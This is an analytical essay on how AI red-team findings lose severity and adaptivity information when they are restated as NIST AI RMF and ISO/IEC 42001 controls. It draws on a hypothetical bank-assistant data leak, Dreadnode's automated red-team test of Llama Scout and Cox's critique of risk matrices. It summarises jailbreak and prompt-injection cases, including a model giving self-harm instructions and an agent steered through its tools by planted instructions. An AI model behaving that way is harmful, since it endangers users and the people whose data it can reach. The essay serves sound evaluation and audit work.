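# What gets lost when red-team findings are translated into compliance controls

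## What does a red-team finding contain, and what does a compliance control ask for?

AI red teaming is testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. Companies that build or use AI do this before release, and some continue afterwards. They record each failure as a finding. Many also follow a compliance framework, a published list of controls, which are measures and outcomes that an organisation should have in place and be able to show. Two widely used frameworks are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. Auditors, customers and regulators often work from the controls and not from the findings, so somebody has to restate the findings in the framework's terms.

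Restating a red-team finding as a compliance control can drop information. The two kinds that matter most for safety are severity, which is how much harm a failure would do in use, and adaptivity, which is how much an attacker's success grows with repeated attempts, learning, skill or resources. Whether the control keeps this information depends partly on what each document can include.

### Red teaming

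*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a Prussian war game of 1812, where blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations for the US government. In the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams on classified computer systems, and in the 1990s other organisations hired "tiger teams" to attack their own defences.

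The practice reached a wider public in August 2023, when thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to attack eight large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, by typing prompts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected that this is a narrow form of red-teaming. A security red team tries to break into a system, while prompting is closer to stress testing and leaves out attacks such as stealing the model or tampering with its training data.

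Definitions of AI red-teaming have stayed loose. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined it broadly as a structured effort to find flaws with adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reproduces that definition. Majumdar and colleagues give much the same working definition, but they report that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria. They also want red teams to question whether a system should exist at all, and who might suffer if it worked as planned. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (March 2025), which draws on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events, still treats how and when to red-team, and who should take part, as open questions.

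Red teaming differs from benchmarking, the other common way to test an AI system. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every system gets the same tasks, so the scores are comparable and a second laboratory can repeat the run. A red teamer starts from a goal and chooses each attempt based on the result of the last one. This is closer to what a real attacker does, but it makes exercises hard to compare because the results depend on who attacked, for how long and with what access. However, some automated "red teaming" tools are effectively benchmarks, since they send a stored list of attack prompts to a model and count the successes.

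### The parts of a finding

A hypothetical example shows what a full finding contains. A bank runs a customer-service assistant that can look up accounts. A tester poses as an ordinary customer and tries to make the assistant reveal another customer's home address. The first forty attempts fail, but on the second day a new approach works in the forty-first. The tester repeats it in ten fresh conversations, and it works in seven.

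| Part of the finding | In the invented case | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain another customer's address | Which failure the tester was looking for, and by omission which ones nobody looked for |
| Conditions and access | Current version, normal safeguards on, a customer's login, no inside knowledge | Who else could do the same |
| Effort | 41 conversations over two days by one experienced tester | What the first success cost |
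| Transcript | Full text of all 51 conversations, failures included | Evidence that others can check and engineers can use for a repair |
| Consequence | One address per successful conversation, from an assistant that can reach every account | How bad the failure would be in use |
| Reproducibility | Seven successes in ten repeats | Whether the first success was a fluke |
| Tester's judgement | A patient amateur would probably find this within a week, and payment records may be open to the same approach | What the tester believes beyond what the tests established |

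The most common summary of such results is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that someone judged successful. Here it is 8 out of 51, or about 16%, but for an attacker who already knows the approach it is 70%. Both figures are correct, and to see why they differ, a reader needs to know how much effort the attack took and how reliably it can be reproduced.

Not every red team records all seven parts. Red teams don't agree on a structure, so a finding may be anything from a long narrative to one row in a spreadsheet. A draft taxonomy from NIST (2026), open for comment until 18 December, would provide some shared vocabulary. It sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. These categories cover the first two rows of the table well. The last row is harder to standardise because it holds an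 opinion. It is also where an experienced tester can warn that someone with more time or money would get further.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its framework on 26 January 2023. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as voluntary, independent of sector and suited to organisations of all sizes. NIST does not certify anyone against it. Its working part, the Core, has four functions:

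- Govern covers the policies, roles and habits through which an organisation handles AI risk.
- Map covers the setting in which a system operates and the risks that arise there.
- Measure covers the testing and tracking of those risks.
- Manage covers the decisions about which risks to act on, and the action itself.

Govern applies across the whole organisation, while the other three functions can apply to one system at one stage of its life. Each function is divided into categories and then subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome in one or two sentences, and compliance teams treat these outcomes as NIST's controls.

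Red-team results most obviously belong under MEASURE 2.7. The full outcome, as given in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, an unofficial copy of NIST's wording, is that the security and resilience of the AI system, as identified under Map, "are evaluated and documented". That wording sets no pass mark, so an organisation that attacks its system, watches it fail and records the failure has evaluated and documented its security. NIST's Playbook, a companion volume of optional suggestions, is more useful to a red teamer. One metric it suggests for this subcategory is time-to-bypass, the time an attacker needs to get past a safeguard, which is a direct but partial measure of adaptivity.

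Safety failures tend to fall under a neighbouring subcategory, MEASURE 2.6, which is more demanding. It calls for regular evaluation of safety risks and for a demonstration that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, which the organisation sets itself under MAP 1.5. *CLS Labs Contributes to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Arbour, 2026) describes actions that the testing firm CLS Security Labs proposed adding to the Playbook in April 2026. They cover MEASURE 2.6, MEASURE 2.7, MAP 1.5 and MANAGE 2.1, which concerns the resources for managing risk. The firm drew them from more than 1.5 million adversarial probes of over 273 models. They are a vendor's proposals and not NIST policy, but they are a fair guide to which subcategories testers expect their findings to fall under.

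Version 1.0 of the framework is due for replacement. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these bears on MEASURE 2.7, though NIST may well revise more than the plan requires. The framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the revision as under way. It also announces an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which would adapt the framework to that setting. NIST's general topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), is named after the term the agency now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Its version of 30 September 2026 still lists the framework and the concept note. No revised framework appears to have come out by early December 2026, so organisations still use version 1.0.

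### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how a product behaves. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) contrasts the standard with "looking at the details of specific AI applications" and presents it as a way to manage risks and opportunities across an organisation. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, whatever its size. It has also become a European standard, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) records that the Slovenian edition was published in May 2026.

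The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which adopts the text without changes, defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". According to a note to the definition, controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume.

In the central procedure, the organisation first sets risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then carries out a risk assessment (clause 6.1.2), in which it assesses each risk's potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies and, "where applicable", its realistic likelihood. It determines a level for each risk, compares that level with the criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. A separate impact assessment (clause 6.1.4) has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and its results feed into the risk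 assessment. A red-team finding can enter either assessment as evidence of what could go wrong and how easily.

In the next step, risk treatment (clause 6.1.3), the organisation chooses what to do about each risk, determines the controls it needs, and checks them against the reference list in Annex A to ensure it has left out nothing necessary. Annex A holds 38 controls in nine groups, which range from policies and internal roles to data, suppliers and customers. The organisation need not use them all, and it may add its own. It records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Management must then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

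A firm can treat a risk without repairing the system. A case study from the Cloud Security Alliance describes how the firm StackAware handled its own use of OpenAI's models under the standard. StackAware accepted one risk as marginal. It relied on OpenAI's promise of indemnity to transfer part of its copyright risk, and it reduced the risk of leaks by opting out of training on its data where possible. It applied all the Annex A controls.

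No control in Annex A mentions red teaming. The closest is A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, which requires the organisation to define and document its measures for checking the system and specify criteria for their use. The implementation guidance in Annex B suggests release criteria and acceptable error rates. It adds that an organisation whose system misses its criteria should reconsider the intended use or manage the deficiency. Elsewhere the guidance names threats such as data poisoning and model theft. However, an organisation does not have to justify departing from the guidance.

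### What a certificate attests

An organisation can declare that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, or it can pay a certification body to check. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that audit and certify management systems, as SGS's *A Guide to the ISO/IEC 42000 Series* explains. According to Sensiba's *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, from an audit firm, the areas examined include ethical, security and operational considerations, management of the system's life cycle, and performance optimisation. The market is young, and DQS's *ISO 42001 Explained*, from another certification body, describes the accreditation arrangements as still being set up.

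An audit compares evidence with criteria, and here the criteria are requirements on the organisation. An auditor who received the bank's finding would check whether the bank had defined its testing measures, whether it had reassessed its risks when planned, and whether a manager with the right authority had accepted the remaining risk. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the auditor to repeat the attack. The certificate attests that a management system conforms to the standard within a scope the organisation set, but not that any particular AI system can withstand a particular attacker.

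Clause 8.3 requires the organisation to verify that its risk treatment works, and to revise the treatment if it does not. If the bank's own red team showed that a safeguard failed and the bank did nothing, an auditor would have grounds to record a nonconformity. Whether the auditor does so depends largely on whether they see the finding, and in what form.

### A difference in kind

A finding describes how a system behaved under attack, whereas most controls describe what an organisation does. Of the 38 controls in ISO's Annex A, 25 use the verb "document". Others call for a process, an allocation of roles or a review. GOVERN 1.3 in NIST's framework calls for processes that determine how much risk management the organisation needs. NIST pairs that item with ISO's clauses on risk assessment and treatment in a crosswalk, a table that links one framework to another.

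It can therefore be true both that the bank's assistant gives away addresses in seven conversations out of ten and that the bank has defined and documented its verification measures. Some controls, such as MEASURE 2.6, do apply to the system itself, and A.7.4 requires the data behind a system to meet the organisation's quality requirements. But even these let the organisation set the threshold. This is deliberate, because the same text has to serve a hospital, a bank and a software start-up, and a threshold that suited one would make little sense for the others.

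### Why organisations translate at all

Despite this mismatch, leaving findings in the testers' own words would probably be worse for safety in most organisations, because the people who can pay for a repair do not read transcripts. Executives have to choose between very different risks, and they need a common measure to do it. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which announces draft guidance on technology risk, argues that expressing technical risks in financial, mission and reputational terms makes them comparable with an enterprise's other risks, so that executives can allocate resources among them.

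Translation also makes a person responsible for a finding. Once a failure is in a risk register with an owner and a treatment plan, someone has to fix it or sign off on accepting it. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track the issues that red teams raise, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new problems. They consider red teaming merely performative without this follow-through. They do not expect an organisation to address every risk that its testers find, so some ranking is unavoidable.

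Controls give buyers and suppliers a shared vocabulary. A company that buys AI from five suppliers cannot easily compare five red-team reports in five formats, but it can ask each supplier about the same list of controls. Suppliers can also use one certificate to answer many customers' questionnaires without revealing attack details that would be dangerous to circulate. ISO therefore promotes the standard as a way to help meet regulatory requirements and build stakeholder trust.

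Regulators also need a fixed structure, because they supervise many firms with few staff. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has a framework for examiners with separate components for testing, for documentation and auditability, and for internal audit and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). A bank that has red-teamed its own assistant has good reason to file the results where an examiner will look for them.

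## How is a finding mapped onto a control?

A finding usually reaches an auditor or examiner in several steps. Someone scores the transcript, gives the finding a weakness category and links that category to an item in a framework. A program then counts the linked items to calculate coverage, the share of the framework's categories that the testers tried at least once. Finally, the organisation files some of this material as audit evidence. Commercial red-teaming platforms now automate most of these steps.

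The hypothetical bank's finding would change along the way roughly as follows.

| Form | In the bank's case | What the step drops | How a reader could recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | Full text of 51 conversations | The tester's opinion of what a more patient attacker could do, unless the tester wrote it down | Ask the tester |
| Scored finding | Address disclosed, score 1.0, severity critical | The failed attempts and the effort behind the first success | Open the transcript |
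| Weakness category | Sensitive information disclosure | Severity, reliability and the amount of data within reach | Open the finding |
| Framework item | MEASURE 2.7 | The kind of weakness | Look up the category, if the tag is still attached to the finding |
| Coverage figure | One more category tested | Whether the attack succeeded | Impossible from the figure alone |
| Audit evidence | A summary with the date and scope of the tests | Whatever the organisation leaves out | Ask for the underlying records |

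Most of these losses are reversible while somebody keeps the earlier form and the reader has access to it.

### The data processing inequality

A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, explains why the earlier forms matter. In plain words, processing a record cannot add information about the thing recorded. Let X be how the system behaves under attack, Y the transcript, and Z a tag that a program computes from the transcript alone. Then

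I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much a person who knows Z learns about X on average. The same limit applies again when another program computes a coverage figure from the tags. Information about the system can stay level from one step to the next, or it can shrink.

The theorem limits how much information a step can preserve, but it doesn't show how much a given step loses or whether anyone needed what was lost. An executive allocating a budget is better served by one line than by 51 transcripts. The theorem also applies only when each form of the finding comes from the previous one alone. A reviewer who knows that the bank's assistant can access payment records, for example, may add information that no transcript contains.

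### From transcript to severity: the Llama Scout test

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) publishes enough numbers from a test to follow a whole set of findings through these steps. All three authors work at Dreadnode, which makes the platform they used and describe.

The target was Llama Scout, a language model from Meta. An operator described the objectives in ordinary English, and an AI agent wrote and ran the attacks. The 68 goals concerned either harmful content or fairness and bias. The agent used three attack strategies that revise prompts in response to the target's answers. It also had five ways of presenting a prompt, one of which left it unchanged. A second model, Kimi K2, both generated the attacks and judged whether they had worked. The agent ran 674 attacks (7,727 individual attempts) in about three hours, and the platform recorded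 573 findings.

Trying every combination of the three strategies and five presentations on all 68 goals would take 1,020 attacks, so the agent cannot have tried them all. A reader cannot tell from the totals which combinations it skipped.

For each attack, the judge gives a score between 0 and 1 for how completely the target complied with the goal. The platform then combines the score with the goal's category to set a severity level:

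- At 0.9 or above, the category decides. Harmful content becomes critical, while fairness and bias becomes high.
- From 0.7 up to 0.9, the finding goes one level lower than its category would otherwise give.
- From 0.5 up to 0.7 it is medium, from 0.3 up to 0.5 it is low, and below 0.3 it is merely informational.

Two findings from the test illustrate the rule. In one, Llama Scout gave detailed instructions for self-harm. In the other, it wrote a job advertisement for a software engineer in gendered language. Both scored 1.0 because the model did everything the attacker wanted, but the first was rated critical and the second high.

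The score therefore measures compliance, and only the category accounts for harm. This is a sensible first approximation, but it cannot separate findings in the same category by how harmful they are. The self-harm instructions have the same score and level as a phishing email that impersonated a bank. A finding rated high may also be either a complete success on a bias goal or an incomplete one on a harmful-content goal, and a reader who has only the level cannot tell which.

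Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard* explains that the platform lets reviewers change a finding's type or severity and record their reasons. It notes that the same score might be critical for a medical advice model and medium for a creative writing tool. A reviewer who makes that change adds knowledge from outside the transcript, which is consistent with the data processing inequality.

### Checking the headline figure

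Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 85%, but the judge labelled only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks, the label for full compliance, and another 20 as partial. The reported rate is higher because, on the dashboard, Dreadnode counts every finding of low severity or above as a success, which gives 573 of 674.

The published totals also suggest what the low-severity findings were.

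| Judge's label | Attacks | Matching severity levels | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak or partial | 401 + 20 = 421 | Critical, high and medium | 232 + 141 + 48 = 421 |
| Refusal | 253 | Low, plus attacks that produced no counted finding | 152 + 101 = 253 |

On the simplest reading, all 152 low-severity findings were refusals that scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Other splits could produce the same totals, but only by coincidence. Dreadnode describes low severity as minimal compliance with the attack's goal, so it may have a reason to count a refusal that partly complies. But when a reviewer reclassifies a finding as a refusal, the platform lowers its severity to informational and stops counting it toward the success rate. Reclassifying all 152 would lower the rate to 421 out of 674, or 62.5%.

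Dheekonda and colleagues give rates of 100% for two of the individual strategies and 96% for the third, which cannot average to the headline rate of 85%. Dreadnode's *Analytics & Reporting* shows the same three rates in a sample dashboard with ten goals per strategy. The sample's totals of 254, 94 and 86 attempts also match the paper's per-goal averages of 25.4, 9.4 and 8.6. The strategy rates therefore appear to describe a much smaller run than the headline rate does.

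The company's documentation also defines success inconsistently. Dreadnode's *Assessments* defines the success rate as the fraction of attempts that achieved the goal, not the fraction of attacks. For the Llama Scout test, the published totals give only a minimum rate under that definition, about 5%, which assumes one successful attempt for each of the 401 jailbreaks. That many jailbreaks is a poor result under any definition, but a compliance officer who copied "85%" into a risk register would be recording a number whose meaning depends on a formula that isn't in the register.

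### From findings to tags

The next step attaches compliance tags, labels that name the framework items a finding is said to bear on. According to Dreadnode's *Compliance*, each attack type carries a predefined set of tags, which the platform applies to every finding that the attack produces. For the Llama Scout findings, Dheekonda and colleagues list five:

- prompt injection, from a list of top ten risks by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP)
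- direct prompt injection, from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems
- jailbreak, also from MITRE ATLAS
- input manipulation, from Google's Secure AI Framework
- MEASURE 2.7, from the NIST framework

The first four describe how the attacker got in, MEASURE 2.7 describes something the organisation does, and none of the five concerns the harm that followed.

Suppose that every finding carries the same five tags, as the published list suggests. The tags then cannot tell one finding from another, and someone who receives only the tags learns nothing about whether a given finding concerns self-harm or a job advertisement. Information theory puts a number on this. The entropy of a label, in bits, is

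H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of findings with each value of the label. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A label that never varies has an entropy of zero. The severity levels split the 573 findings into 232 critical, 141 high, 48 medium and 152 low, or shares of 0.405, 0.246, 0.084 and 0.265. The four terms of the sum are about 0.53, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.51, which gives roughly 1.8 bits per finding. The most that four levels could carry is 2 bits.

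The comparison measures only how well each label separates the findings, not how much the separation matters. It also gives full weight to severity levels based on doubtful scores.

The tags may not have been identical. Dreadnode's *Goal Categories* links fairness and bias to a different NIST item, MEASURE 2.11, and harmful content to a different OWASP category, sensitive information disclosure. Neither tag appears in the published list for Llama Scout. If the platform did apply them, the two groups of goals would have different tags, which would carry up to one bit of information per finding. The tags would then distinguish the job advertisement from the self-harm instructions, but not the self-harm instructions from the phishing email.

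The finding on self-harm instructions is tagged MEASURE 2.7, which Dheekonda and colleagues describe as "measuring AI risk" but which concerns security. Such instructions are a safety failure, so they fit at least as well under MEASURE 2.6, which is more demanding. A compliance team that relied on the tag alone would hold one of the most serious findings in the test to the easier requirement.

### Crosswalks between frameworks

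An organisation that works with several frameworks often maps a finding to one of them, then uses a crosswalk to map it to the others. NIST hosts a crosswalk from its own framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It lists ISO items beside each NIST subcategory but does not indicate how closely they match.

The effect on a security finding is odd. MEASURE 2.7 leads to seven ISO items:

- data for developing and enhancing the system
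- roles and responsibilities
- alignment with other organisational policies
- the impact assessment process
- objectives for responsible development
- documentation of design and development
- objectives for responsible use

The list omits verification and validation, as well as the clauses on risk assessment. MEASURE 2.6 does map to verification and validation, and to one of the risk assessment clauses. If a team tags the self-harm finding as MEASURE 2.7 and follows the crosswalk literally, it will reach items on data and policy but miss those on testing and risk. An experienced practitioner would notice the omission, but a program that only joins the two tables has no way to detect it.

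In NIST IR 8477, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) define a crosswalk as a mapping that states only that two items are related. A user cannot tell whether the items are equivalent, merely overlap, or include one that is a prerequisite for the other. The NIST report recommends that mappers write down who the mapping is for and why it exists, because in a crosswalk that note is the only context a user gets.

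They also offer more informative kinds of mapping. One uses relations from set theory and requires the mapper to say whether they are comparing the two items' wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. This choice can change which relation applies. For example, two items that differ only in "users" and "individuals" intersect in wording but may be equal in meaning.

The Secure Controls Framework, a large catalogue of security controls, has applied these relations to both AI frameworks. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) covers the NIST framework, and its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026) covers the ISO standard. Most of the examples here come from those two mappings, but the "superset of" example comes from Scarfone and colleagues.

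| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The same content, though not necessarily the same words | MEASURE 2.7 and a control on evaluating the security and resilience of AI |
| Subset of | The second item contains all of the first and more | GOVERN 1.3, on how much risk management an organisation needs, and a control on its whole risk management programme |
| Superset of | The first item contains all of the second and more | An item on managing and protecting physical access, and one on managing it |
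| Intersects with | The items overlap, and each has content that the other lacks | MEASURE 2.7 and a control on achieving resilience requirements |
| No relationship | The items share nothing | ISO/IEC 42001's normative references and every control in the catalogue |

Many links in these mappings are partial. For the ISO standard, all the links from the clauses on organisational context up to risk assessment are "subset of" or "intersects with" rather than "equal". The same is true of most links from NIST's Govern function. In the Measure function, by contrast, ten of the thirteen subcategories in the second category have at least one "equal" link, probably because the catalogue's AI controls follow NIST's wording closely. But MEASURE 2.6 has only partial links.

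Partial overlaps cause the most trouble when mappings are chained. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, but overlap does not carry over. A control on AI security may overlap with one on general resilience, which may overlap with one on backup power, even though preventing jailbreaks has nothing to do with backup power. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn users not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

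The relation types are also easy to lose. Scarfone and colleagues point out that anyone can reduce a richer mapping to a crosswalk by deleting the relations. To restore them, an expert has to review the pairs again. Even a perfect mapping between controls does not show how well a particular finding fits the first control in the chain.

Some attacks have no suitable control. Conventional cybersecurity has had much longer than AI to build its mappings, so its figures give a sense of what is achievable. Open Security Architecture compares the 706 techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of cyberattacks with NIST's main list of security controls. An existing mapping links 466 of the techniques, or 66%, to at least one control. It lists 96 as having no applicable control, and the other 144 are missing because the mapping covers an older version of the catalogue. AI frameworks are changing too, so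 their mappings will probably need frequent updates.

### Coverage figures

Calculating coverage discards more than any earlier step because it turns a set of tagged findings into a percentage. Dreadnode's platform shows a progress bar for each framework with the share of categories that the testers tried. In its documentation, Dreadnode gives the example of 17% for OWASP, or one category out of six, and advises the user to test the rest before deciding whether to deploy.

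OWASP's list has ten categories, and the same documentation names all of them, but Dheekonda and colleagues name only six to which the platform maps findings. That would explain why the denominator is six, since one category out of ten would be 10%. A full bar may therefore show coverage of only the categories the tool can tag, rather than the whole framework.

Coverage counts the categories tested, regardless of what the tests find. The Llama Scout test made 674 attacks in one OWASP category, prompt injection, which gave it 17% coverage. A single failed attempt would have produced the same figure. Another month of testing in that category would not have raised it, even if the testers had found something far worse, but one quick attempt in a new category would have raised it to 33%. A team whose managers judge it by coverage therefore has a reason to test broadly and shallowly, though it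 is unclear how many teams are judged this way.

The coverage figure is useful for planning because it shows testers where they have not looked, which is harder to see from transcripts. Dreadnode recommends reading coverage together with success rates when making a deployment decision. The percentage is misleading when someone reports it alone as a measure of safety.

### What reaches the auditor

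The strongest defence of this kind of mapping is that the platform discards very little. Each Dreadnode finding keeps its tags, severity, score, most successful prompt, the target's response and a link to the full conversation. Dreadnode's *Export* describes a file with one row for every attempt, including those the attack abandoned, together with the judge's reasoning. An engineer could use that file to reconstruct nearly everything in the first two rows of the bank's table and to determine whether the 152 low findings were refusals.

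So the loss mainly affects people who receive only the tags or the coverage figure. They may well be the people the organisation did the mapping for, such as customers, board members and outside auditors. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming Executive Reports* promotes a PDF summary for executives who, in the company's view, need high-level insights instead of technical detail. Dreadnode's *Reports* lets users choose which sections to include and filter the tables of findings. Both features are reasonable, but they let the organisation under examination decide what to leave out.

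Suppressing findings can also change the compliance figures. According to *Red Teaming Dashboards*, a page of the security firm Mend.io's documentation, users can suppress a finding if they give a reason. The platform then removes it from statistics and summary reports, and the attack success rate in the framework compliance section changes accordingly. Suppression can be justified, for example when a judge has made an obvious mistake. But an auditor who sees only the summary cannot tell whether a suppressed finding was a mistake or just inconvenient.

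Dreadnode suggests exporting its compliance data as evidence of adversarial testing for the EU AI Act, the NIST framework or industry rules. The data is good evidence that testing took place, but an auditor needs the findings themselves to judge what the testing found. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that attack success rates differ from session to session, so the auditor may not be able to repeat the result.

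### Attempts to improve the mapping

Companies that sell red teaming know about the translation problem but tend to attribute it to the categories. Gautam makes this case for HackerOne, a security firm that offers AI red teaming, in *Advancing AI Red Teaming*. An attacker may plant an instruction in content that an AI agent reads and then work through the agent's tools one after another. If a tester files this attack under a category made for ordinary web applications, Gautam argues, the record loses critical context about how the system failed. Gautam adds that when a finding does not make clear how exploitable a weakness is, compliance teams interpret it conservatively and business units set different priorities. Lost information can therefore cause too much alarm as well as too little.

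To remedy this, HackerOne now classifies findings under newer OWASP lists, including one for AI agents with categories such as tool abuse and failures of trust between agents. It also automatically cross-references each accepted finding to frameworks, including NIST's and MITRE ATLAS, so security and compliance staff no longer match them by hand in spreadsheets. HackerOne states that this is not regulatory certification and does not guarantee compliance.

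The new categories should help with the third row of the bank's table, where a finding is classified as a kind of weakness. A category for tool abuse preserves detail that "injection" does not. Automation should make the links more consistent, but not more complete. Gautam describes a finding as carrying its exploitation technique, weakness class and framework mapping through to the audit. Gautam does not list severity or the attacker's effort, although the engagement report may well record them.

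Researchers have tried to unify the frameworks themselves. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, and argues that ordinary crosswalks hide real differences between them. The EU law, unlike the ISO standard, governs particular systems and the companies responsible for them. One control may therefore correspond to several items in another framework, or several controls to one item. Dhiman proposes eight shared domains, one of which covers robustness, accuracy and security together. The paper also describes UGAF-ITS, a related scheme that reduces the same three documents to twelve controls for intelligent transport systems.

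Domains this broad would make the tags even less specific, since most red-team findings would probably fall into one or two of them. Dhiman compensates by linking every control back to its source clauses and forward to the evidence. The scheme also records three separate verdicts on risk, so a favourable internal measurement cannot hide that the law treats a system as high-risk. Dhiman illustrates the scheme with two worked examples, a hospital system that triages scans and a bank's credit scoring, but nobody has yet tested it in a field study. The scheme would help an auditor only if the organisation also grants access to the linked evidence.

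## What happens to the severity of a finding?

A severity score can measure how fully the system complied with the attacker's request, how harmful the output is in itself, or how much harm would follow in the actual deployment. The last depends on who uses the system, what it can reach and whether anyone would notice in time.

The bank's finding shows how much the degree of compliance can differ from the degree of harm. The assistant complied completely by giving the tester a customer's home address. For most customers, that is a fairly mild disclosure. But the assistant can reach every account, and some customer may be hiding from a violent former partner. A score based only on compliance would be the same whether the assistant held ten accounts or ten million. The rule behind the Llama Scout severity levels combines compliance with the kind of content and leaves a human reviewer to account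 for the deployment.

Some incident records separate harms more carefully. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,498 incidents and separately rates direct, indirect and inferred harm for each of ten kinds of harm. A red-team finding seldom involves direct harm, because the victim in the test is usually imaginary. Its severity is almost entirely an inference about a deployment the tester may know little about.

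### How a consequence becomes a rating

Many organisations rate risks with a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other. The assessor picks a band on each axis and reads the rating from the cell where they meet. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a severity band may be a word such as "catastrophic", a rough description such as a single death, or a numerical range. The cell may contain a word, a priority or a score. On a five-by-five matrix, the score is often the product of the two band numbers, from 1 to 25.

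Red teamers can usually say something about severity, but likelihood is harder to judge. The bank's tester succeeded in seven repeats out of ten, but that does not show how many customers will try the attack. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), written for companies that aim to build AI with general, human-level abilities, describes a variant of the risk rating that replaces likelihood with vulnerability. The assessor judges mainly whether effective safeguards exist. Red-team results are direct evidence of this, but the rating no longer shows how often the harm will occur.

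### Cox's results on risk matrices

The best-known critique of the method is by Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. Cox compares a matrix's ratings with a quantitative measure of risk:

risk = likelihood × severity

If severity is a sum of money, this is the expected loss, the average loss over many repetitions.

One of Cox's results is that a risk matrix can give identical ratings to very different risks, a problem called range compression. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Compression tends to be worst in the top severity band, because it often has no upper limit. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, JPT's summary of a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel on the oil industry, gives an example in which every loss above $20 million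 is "catastrophic". In that matrix, a loss of $20 million gets the same severity rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout.

A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through the reasoning. All combinations with the same risk R lie on the curve

likelihood = R / severity

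which slopes downwards as severity rises. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow the curve. Where the curve crosses two neighbouring cells with different ratings, some points in the higher-rated cell lie below it and some points in the lower-rated cell lie above it. The matrix ranks those pairs the wrong way round.

No choice of colours removes all such errors, so Cox requires only weak consistency, which means that every risk in the top category (red) is larger than every risk in the bottom category (green). A red cell can therefore never share an edge with a green one. Cox also requires that a green risk growing in both likelihood and severity pass through an intermediate colour before it becomes red, and that equal risks have the same colour as far as a grid allows, at least at the extremes.

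Together, Cox's requirements force a matrix to colour every cell in the lowest likelihood band and the lowest severity band green, so the rarest failures are green however severe they are. A consistent matrix cannot colour even the catastrophic cell in the lowest likelihood band red, because that band reaches down to zero and the cell therefore includes risks so unlikely that their expected loss is close to nothing.

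### When a matrix is worse than guessing

The errors are most serious when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's example of a two-by-two matrix in which likelihood and severity always add up to a constant. The example is easy to check if both scales run from 0 to 1, the bands divide at 0.5 and the constant is 0.75:

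- If severity is between 0.25 and 0.5, likelihood is also in the low band. The matrix rates the hazard low, and its risk is between 0.125 and 0.141.
- If severity is below 0.25 or above 0.5, one of the two is high. The matrix rates the hazard medium, and its risk is below 0.125.

Every hazard that the matrix rates medium is therefore smaller than every hazard it rates low. A coin toss would do better.

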